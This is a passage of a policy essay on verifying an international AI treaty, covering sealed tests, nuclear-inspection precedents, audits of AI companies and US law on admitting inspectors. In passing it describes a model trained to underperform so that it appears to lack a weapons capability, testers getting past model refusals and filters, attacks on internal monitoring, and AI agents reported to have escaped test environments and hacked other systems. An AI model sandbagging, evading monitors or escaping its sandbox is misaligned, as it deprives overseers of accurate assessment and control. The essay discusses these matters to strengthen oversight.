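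By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model contract with the IAEA, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and the work ended in 2002. The joint working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent such inspections. Shea ran the IAEA's side of the project and so had reason to view it favorably, but scientists did demonstrate a prototype in 2009. The governments never signed the agreements needed to use the system.

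### A sealed test for AI models

AI auditors could use the same idea. Suppose American experts wanted to test a Chinese company's model. They would write 200 secret questions, encrypt them and load them onto a computer that both countries had helped to build. The company would load its model, and a matching hash would confirm that this was the version its customers use. The computer would run the test, grade the answers, show whether the score was above or below an agreed limit, and erase everything else.

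Testing an AI model is harder than measuring plutonium because both sides have secrets to protect. The barrier used in plutonium measurements had to protect only the host's secrets. The computer used for an AI test would have to hide the questions from the Chinese company and the model's weights from the Americans. Whichever country housed the computer would have a strong incentive to break into it.

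The host's motives also differ. In the Trilateral Initiative, a country would have wanted to show that it was giving up plutonium, and the box would have confirmed that the plutonium was there. An AI company would want to show that its model lacks an ability, which is much easier to fake. The company could train the model to do badly on nuclear questions, and a box that showed only "below the limit" would hide any strange answers that might have revealed the deception.

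Even a one-word verdict can leak information if someone can run the test often enough. A country could load a fake model that gave whatever answers its scientists wanted to check, then see whether the score went up. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, but twenty of them could in theory distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to identify the correct answers to ten questions with four choices each. The treaty would therefore have to limit the number of runs and require a single verdict for the whole set of questions.

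Grading is another difficulty. A computer can easily mark multiple-choice questions, but a real designer would have a long conversation with the model, and a computer would need something close to a weapons expert's knowledge to grade that. A fixed test also can't follow up on a promising answer as a human tester would, so it would probably underestimate what a skilled user could get from the model.

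A more practical version would use unclassified limits, as the Trilateral Initiative did. Auditors could test models on public physics and engineering related to weapons work and require strong filters on any model that passed, without having to show that a model contained secret information. The leading models would probably all pass, so the test would not identify the most dangerous one, but it would give governments an agreed reason to demand filters on all of them. Each nuclear-weapon state could then test its own companies' models with its own secret questions and tell other governments only the verdict, which they would have to decide whether to believe.

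### Three inspections or seven

Governments decide partly on political grounds how much doubt to accept. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether a nuclear test ban should allow seven inspections a year or three. Scientists could detect underground explosions with seismographs but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It had once asked for 20 visits a year.

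The number of inspections did make a technical difference. Suppose the seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test with three visits, and a 55 percent chance with seven. But governments could not calculate which chance was good enough. A government that feared spies might think 28 percent would deter cheating, while one that feared secret tests might find even 55 percent too low.

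Daley similarly describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. By then each leader had also staked some of his authority on his number. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that American officials had hinted they would settle for three or four, and felt cheated when they asked for more. President Kennedy had to persuade a Senate where many members thought seven was too few. The two sides still disagreed about how the inspections would work, so compromising on five might not have produced a comprehensive ban.

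Governments would have many numbers to dispute in an AI treaty, such as MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year or the pass mark in a sealed test. Daley warns that better monitoring may not settle these disputes, because it can also expose more secrets, and domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand even more access.

The Trilateral Initiative's experts assumed that a country would gain a strategic advantage if it took back about 1 percent of the material under inspection, and they used that figure to work out how many containers to check. They never formally adopted the figure, so neither the American nor the Russian government had to defend it in public.

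## Audits that AI companies already undergo

Outsiders already check the leading AI companies, while governments are still arguing over how much doubt an inspection treaty could tolerate. If those checks are good enough, countries might accept each other's results instead of creating an international inspectorate. Five kinds of check were in force by December 2026.

| Check | Who does it | By what power | What they see | After a bad result |
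|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | National AI institutes in the United States and Britain | Agreements with the companies | Models before release, sometimes with protections removed | The company decides what to fix |
| US early-access framework | Federal officials | A voluntary scheme, with export controls in the background | Top models up to 30 days before release | Officials may seek a delay or force a withdrawal |
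| White House Accord | An outside auditor, so far chosen by the company | A signed promise | Whether the company's controls work | The auditor reports to a committee of the board |
| Embedded evaluators | Non-profits and private firms | Contracts with the companies | Internal tools, records and staff | They publish their findings, with redactions |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Law | Documents, the model and sometimes source code | Fines and limits on sale |

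### Government testers in London and Washington

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one, which is part of NIST, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither has a legal right to test a company's models, so they rely on agreements, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024.

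Some of this testing directly concerns biological weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI described how British testers had attacked the protections that stop its models from giving dangerous help with biology. OpenAI had let the testers use versions with some protections removed and read the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to fix its software and retrain its filters. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a general way past its filters and that it had restructured the filters in response.

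This is probably the closest any government has come to a weapons audit. But the testers could not have forced the companies to act on the reports, and other governments know about the results mainly because the companies chose to describe them.

The US government has more leverage than its institute does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which officials can examine the best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

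An American company can therefore lose weeks of sales over a bad result. Foreign governments still learn very little from the framework because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November. They can't tell whether officials held a model back because of weapons, hacking or something else.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

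On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, signed a short agreement with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control.

The first layer monitors a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. In the second layer, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get solved.

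These audits mostly resemble ordinary financial audits. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which is easier than measuring how much a model could help someone make a weapon. A company with a very dangerous model could pass if it had good controls. A company could also pass with weak controls if the auditor had no firm standard to compare them with. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so the auditors started work before those standards existed.

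The Accord creates no legal duties and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

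The signatories do not include Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo, or the university groups and small firms that make biological design tools. For foreign governments, the main weakness is that the auditor's report goes to the company's board. The companies could publish their reports or give them to an ally's AI institute, but they have not promised to do either.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

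Anthropic had already gone further than the Accord. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee.

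Six METR employees began working at Anthropic the following month. They have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company was also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

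METR's earlier work shows why the access matters. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 mainly from outside, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten working days of access. Most of that information came from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the published summary.

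Reviewers without embedded access could still criticize a company's reasoning. In May METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not support its claim that the danger from automated AI research was very low. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. An auditor of weapons risks would need the same freedom to reject a company's reasoning while agreeing with its conclusion.

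The terms have improved since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report to assess the danger of models acting against their developer's wishes. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither. The review began under the old rules but came out on 20 October, after the METR team had moved in.

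The first results from the deeper access followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July had posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version of Anthropic's August risk report differed from the private version, which METR had read. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's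 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public statement was defensible, but it made a close call look clearer than it was. The same could easily happen with a close verdict on weapons, such as Anthropic's on Mythos 5 in June, because outsiders who see only the published report have to rely on the company's account of how close it was.

### What readers may not see

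In the larger of METR's two November reports, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

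That right would be worth copying into a treaty, since it lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. But it wouldn't be enough for a suspicious government. Chinese officials who read METR's report would have to believe an American non-profit's account of evidence that an American company had redacted. A weapons audit would probably need even more redactions.

METR's published embedded assessments so far concern automated research, and none measures uplift in biology, chemistry or nuclear physics. SecureBio is better qualified to measure that uplift. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

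### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible but argues that the terms give them less access than employees have. Assessors get what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and early versions of a model. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

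Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that its models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

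The rule on employees would work badly for weapons inspectors. Under Apollo's terms, the American and British visitors to Soviet institutes in 1991 would have needed other proof to report the staff's admission about smallpox, though they could have reported that their hosts refused to confirm the admission.

These first assessments examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. None is about weapons, but they may still help indirectly, because a company that cannot monitor its own agents will struggle to monitor its customers. In October, METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

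### What the law requires in Europe and Illinois

The European Union has the only power in the table that foreign officials can use against an unwilling American company. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which can include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

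Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can request access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers belong to a body that acts for 27 countries, which makes them the closest thing to an international AI inspectorate. However, a company could avoid them by not selling a model in Europe, and the Act does not cover military systems. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests that companies run before release. The Commission may soon find out whether they are right. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which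 have both disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

American states have moved towards audits more slowly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The catastrophic risks it covers include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

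An annual audit would let the public compare findings from year to year, and a company could not cancel it after a dispute with the auditor. But a developer may release several models between audits, and a federal law could override the Illinois law before the first audit takes place. Another weakness is that California counts a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

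Amodei now wants federal legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for it. Such a law would in effect make Anthropic's competitors accept what Anthropic has accepted voluntarily.

### Accepting another country's audit

Supporters of mutual recognition would build on these national checks. Each country would audit its own companies to an agreed standard, and the others would accept the results. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on mutual recognition for its most sensitive tests. American model weights and nuclear secrets would stay under American control, and governments could start with the staff they already have.

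Regulators in other industries have succeeded in relying on each other's inspections. Since 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to rely on inspections of medicine factories by the regulators of every EU country, and they can rely on its inspections. To prepare, each side spent years studying how the other's inspectors worked. Drug inspectors also had decades of shared experience in judging whether a factory is clean, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about what a test score means.

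When countries recognize one another's audits, a weak audit affects every country that relies on it, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. Other countries had largely accepted the aircraft's approval by the American regulator, which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China and then Europe grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Trust was slow to return, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

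### Certifying the regulator

An international body could reduce that danger by inspecting the national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes such a body. It would certify countries whose oversight of AI met an international standard and leave national authorities to oversee the companies. Members could refuse imports that depended on AI from an uncertified country, and stop selling that country chips and other inputs for AI.

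The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) already works roughly like this. In early 2015 its auditors found serious faults in how Thailand licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea refused Thai airlines new flights, and in June ICAO publicly red-flagged the country. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017 without international inspectors having to approve any Thai aircraft.

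For AI, the certifying body could check whether a national institute has legal powers, enough experts, secure premises and independence from the companies. It could watch the institute conduct a test without seeing the questions, and ask for proof that past failures led to action. Its staff would not need to see a company's code, which should make the plan easier for the United States and China to accept than mutual inspection.

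The United States might not pass. Its institute tests models by agreement, the Accord is a promise, and the early-access framework is secret. Britain has capable testers but no law requiring companies to admit them. The EU would do better on legal powers, although most of the leading developers are elsewhere. Thailand changed its system because it needed access to foreign airports. It seems unlikely that enough countries would give up American AI to put similar pressure on the United States, which also makes or controls many of the inputs they would have to withhold.

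Certification also provides little evidence of whether a state is cheating. Even an honest, well-staffed institute could miss a model in a military laboratory. The plan covers civilian AI, as its title makes clear, so it would help mainly against lone actors and terrorist groups.

### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it

Most of the present system depends on goodwill. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to renew the contract, and a government can change its institute's priorities, as the Trump administration did when it renamed the American institute in 2025. Trump's dispute with Anthropic put the testing of the company's models for nuclear risks in doubt. Altman's pledge shrank in two months without anyone formally breaking it. A foreign government would be unwise to give up its own right of inspection for arrangements like these.

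Money is a further difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable report could therefore harm a product that Accenture's own business relies on. Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or governments, but that neither source exists yet. It also concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

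METR is in a stronger position. It evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and in August it announced that it had secured around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. It also criticized Anthropic's February report, which is good evidence that it will contradict a company. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to work on site. Auditors are also attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

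A rival government would want an auditor that is independent of the company's government as well as the company. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them worse than American ones on performance, cost and security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may have been fair, but Chinese officials had reason to suspect that CAISI was helping American companies sell their products. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese institute that cleared a Chinese model.

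### Do testers in different countries agree?

Joint tests could show whether the suspicion is justified. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in 2024, including its abilities in biology. Both found that they could routinely get past its built-in refusals with public methods. Their agreement is encouraging, but each institute mostly used its own tests, so their joint report could not show whether two teams would get the same score from the same questions.

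The international network of AI institutes has tried shared tests. Ten members, not including China, launched the network in November 2024. Three of them, the United States, Britain and Singapore, led a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages.

Singapore led the second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Testers from nine members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. The models' protections were stronger in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The grading also varied in reliability, as an AI grader and a human reviewer sometimes disagreed. An institute that tested only in English could therefore, in good faith, pass a model that would fail another institute's tests in other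 languages.

A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of private information. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), says the main aim was to understand problems with the testing methods, so the scores mattered less. None of the three exercises tested whether AI could help someone develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The exercises are useful practice, but they don't show whether two institutes would reach the same verdict on a dangerous model.

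Two institutes using identical methods would still sometimes disagree. Suppose each asks a model 100 questions drawn from the same large pool, and a score of 80 or more counts as worrying. If the model can answer 85 percent of the pool, the institutes will reach opposite verdicts about 12 percent of the time by chance. A treaty would need a rule for these cases, such as requiring a larger second test, because each side might otherwise take the difference as proof of cheating.

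The United States and China could try a joint audit without inspecting anyone. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, so an American and a Chinese institute could each run the same unclassified biology questions on it, in English and Chinese, and exchange their scores and transcripts. They would not need Moonshot's permission or have to reveal any company's secrets.

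## Whether the law would let international inspectors into an AI company

Anyone can examine a downloadable model such as Kimi, but inspectors can examine a closed model only if the company consents or a law overrides its refusal. Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that creates an AI inspectorate, and a company in San Francisco refuses to let the inspectors test the weights of an unreleased model, read the results of the company's own tests for weapons-design capability, or visit its offices.

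An AI company that refused to admit inspectors would probably win in court if Congress had not passed a law to carry out the treaty. Many treaties create duties only for governments until a legislature turns them into domestic law. Chief Justice John Roberts described the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of these in the Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Without such a law, the US government would have broken its promise to the other members of the AI treaty, but an American judge would have no legal basis for ordering the company to let inspectors in.

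### How the United States admitted chemical inspectors

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until April 1997. The vote was 74 to 26, seven more than the two-thirds majority a treaty needs, and the Senate added 28 conditions, according to the White House's *To the Senate of the United States* (1997). The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* says the main concerns were how to protect American businesses during inspections and whether the treaty would eliminate chemical weapons. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages.

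Under the act, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, American officials must tell a plant's owner about an OPCW inspection and ask for consent. The owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". The officials can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present to object. For a routine inspection they need an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. They must show that the plant handles chemicals it has to declare and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and they must specify what the inspectors want to search. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law.

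A challenge inspection is harder to carry out because, if the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act.

The act also bars inspectors from looking at research data unless the CWC requires it. An AI company's test results and training records are research data, so a law that copied this wording could exclude much of what the inspectors came for. To give inspectors access, the AI treaty would have to name those records.

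Samples that inspectors take in the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention may not go to a laboratory abroad, so foreign laboratories cannot check an American result. The Senate insisted on this rule before ratification, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*. A similar rule would do less harm in an AI audit, because inspectors could test the weights on the company's own servers, but they would still need permission to take the scores out of the country.

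The president can also refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The act does not require him to give evidence or get a judge's approval. Inspecting almost any unreleased frontier model would meet that test, so a president who disliked the AI treaty could use the same power to stop every important inspection. The CWC has no matching exception, and a refusal could put the United States in breach of it. If China passed a similar law for AI, inspectors would see only what each government allowed.

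Congress followed much the same pattern in 2006 for the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Another part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code provides for inspections by consent or administrative warrant, and for a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day that somebody blocks access. At the maximum rate, the example company in San Francisco could refuse for a year and pay about $9 million. That is a small sum for a leading AI developer, so an AI law would need penalties linked to revenue.

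### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let safety inspectors search workplaces without a warrant, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* recounts. But inspectors could get a warrant without suspecting a particular business of a violation if they showed that they had chosen it under reasonable general standards.

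The Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the most useful recent case. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The court struck down the rule because owners could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment. A subpoena that the owner could contest would have been enough, and officers could have guarded the records in the meantime. A judge could similarly order an AI company to preserve its logs and weights while it contested an inspection.

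The court applies looser rules to "closely regulated" businesses, but in *Patel* it counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. This weakens part of the Justice Department's argument for CWC inspections in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), which relied partly on the heavy regulation of chemical manufacturing. The department's conclusion still holds, because the act requires consent or a warrant. AI companies have a much shorter history of regulation than chemical plants. A government lawyer could argue that frontier models pose the "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" that the court did not see in hotels, but writing a warrant requirement into the law would be safer.

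Routine inspections of AI companies should be possible if Congress requires developers to declare their frontier models and lets the inspectorate visit every declared developer once a year. A judge would have little reason to call that selection unfair. A company that refused entry would delay the inspectors by perhaps a few days, or longer if it appealed.

The Justice Department admitted that the government might sometimes lack the evidence for a criminal warrant to search an undeclared site, in which case the challenge inspection could not go ahead. It argued that the United States would still be complying with the CWC, because the treaty lets a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches. An AI treaty would need the same clause. Congress would also have to create a crime on which a warrant could be based. Owning a model that is highly capable in virology is not illegal,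 so the law would have to ban something more specific, such as hiding a model from the inspectorate or falsifying the model's test results.

Inspectors who live at the company, as Choussat and Khoja propose, would be even harder to fit into this system, because warrants under the 1998 act have a start date and an end date. David Koplow, a law professor who studied American and Soviet agreements in the 1980s, concluded that some methods of verification would need a warrant and that others "could not be implemented at all" (Koplow, in *Arms Control Inspection*). Congress might avoid this problem by requiring a licence to train frontier models and making inspection a condition of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at the nuclear power plants it licenses.

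Some lawyers doubted that even the chemical weapons inspections were lawful. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* called the ban on unreasonable searches "an obvious difficulty", since international staff would choose the targets and carry out the searches. The warrant procedure answers most of that objection, because an American judge has to approve any search the owner resists.

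### What a burned thumb means for an AI law

The defendant in *Bond* was Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who discovered that her husband had got her closest friend pregnant. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed the chemicals nearly every time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act, which defines a chemical weapon so broadly that it seemed to cover what she had done.

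All nine justices agreed that the conviction had to be overturned. The majority held that a court should not read the act as covering purely local crimes, which are normally a matter for the states, without a clear indication from Congress, and it found none.

A US AI company could cite *Bond* if the government relied on broad wording in an existing law. The case would not help it much if Congress had passed an act specifically for AI inspections, because selling a model nationwide is not a local matter. Judges would probably still want clear wording before letting foreign officials read a company's code, so the act should name weights, test results, training records and logs rather than rely on a phrase such as "relevant materials".

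The justices in *Bond* did not decide whether to limit a 1920 ruling, in a case about migratory birds, that Congress can pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even where the Constitution might not otherwise give it the power. Three justices wanted to limit that ruling. The dispute probably matters less for AI than for the local crime in *Bond*, because Congress can already regulate interstate and foreign commerce.

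### When showing a model counts as an export

Another reason for our company to refuse is that American export law may forbid it to comply. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is legally exporting it to that person's country. If inspectors from five foreign countries read the same controlled file in San Francisco, the company has made five exports. Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

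The US government applied this rule broadly on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government was worried about a way to bypass the models' cybersecurity protections, but Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

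The order came in an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. This order was new in that it banned every foreigner in the world.

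Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to impose export controls on Anthropic's model Fable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order plausible on its face and thought that export law most clearly covers the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. It is much less clear that someone who only types questions has received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the rules. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. One customer with staff in Canada sued, but Commerce withdrew the controls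 less than three weeks after imposing them and Anthropic restored Fable by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), leaving the legal question unsettled.

Inspectors have a good argument that no export has taken place if they test the model through an ordinary account, but not if they handle the weights or read the training code. This is a problem because an audit needs access to more than the public version of the model.

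The US government can remove this obstacle much more easily than the constitutional ones. On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees from the Mythos licence rule, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. It could do the same for a list of inspectors. The export regulations already have an exception for items that the IAEA and the OPCW need for official inspections, and Commerce could add the AI inspectorate to it. But Commerce could cancel an exception it had granted by letter just as easily, perhaps shortly before an inspection, so Congress should write the exception into the inspection act.

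### Trade secrets, state secrets and users' conversations

The company will also say that inspectors could ruin it by leaking its methods. Managed access would protect some of those methods, and the company could seek compensation under American law if others leaked. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes one. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, but the 1998 act provides a partial remedy by letting companies sue the US government when an inspector's actions take their property without fair payment.

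Compensation would be a bigger problem with AI. A court would have to value a training method as of the day a competitor learned it, and it could be worth billions of dollars. The company would also have to prove that the leak came from an inspector, when former employees and hackers might have had the same information. Congress might cap claims, but that would make companies less willing to consent to inspections.

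Classified information is a harder problem because money cannot remedy its disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain information* exempts sites of "direct national security significance" from IAEA access and forbids officials to give the agency restricted data, a legal category of nuclear secrets. American officials must escort IAEA inspectors at all times, and citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism cannot take part in inspections.

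Leading AI companies increasingly do secret work. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A company with similar contracts could keep that work in a separate building and ask the government to exclude the building from inspection. A dishonest government could then move a weapons-design project there.

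American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted data from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". If a model answered a bomb-design question correctly, the company might therefore be legally barred from showing the answer to the inspectors who had asked the question. The inspectors might have to accept American officials' judgment of the answer instead.

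Users' conversations are easier to protect, though they still need rules. A 1986 federal law restricts when email and storage companies can hand over the contents of customers' messages, but it is unclear how far it covers chatbots. An inspection act could limit inspectors to conversations that the company had already flagged, with names removed, and require a separate warrant to identify anyone. For European users, EU data-protection law also limits what a company can send to authorities outside Europe, but it recognises some demands based on an international agreement, which is one advantage of a treaty over an informal arrangement.

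### A Chinese company that refuses

If the inspectorate made the same request in Beijing, the company's wishes would matter much less. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Its state-secrets law, revised in 2024, is broad enough for officials to classify much about an advanced model. An employee who showed inspectors a training log without permission would be taking a serious risk.

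Inspections are possible under these laws because the government that enforces them can also give approval. China already admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants. Chinese courts would be unlikely to stop an AI inspection that Beijing wanted, or to help the inspectors if Beijing objected.

This difference could cause trouble if an American judge refused a warrant for an inspection that the US president had promised in good faith. Beijing might regard the refusal as cheating and reject the next American request in return. The treaty should therefore state what happens when a court blocks an inspection, for example by requiring the host to offer other evidence within a fixed time.

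### European inspectors who already enter companies

The European Union has more experience of sending international officials into private businesses. When the European Commission suspects a cartel, its staff can arrive without warning, copy records, seal rooms and question employees. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal, and International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million in 2024 because an employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. The second case would be a useful precedent for penalizing an AI company that deleted its logs.

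The EU's nuclear rules are an even closer match. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, European Commission inspectors can enter civil nuclear sites in any member country and see the relevant records. If a company resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. IAEA inspectors often work alongside the Commission's inspectors.

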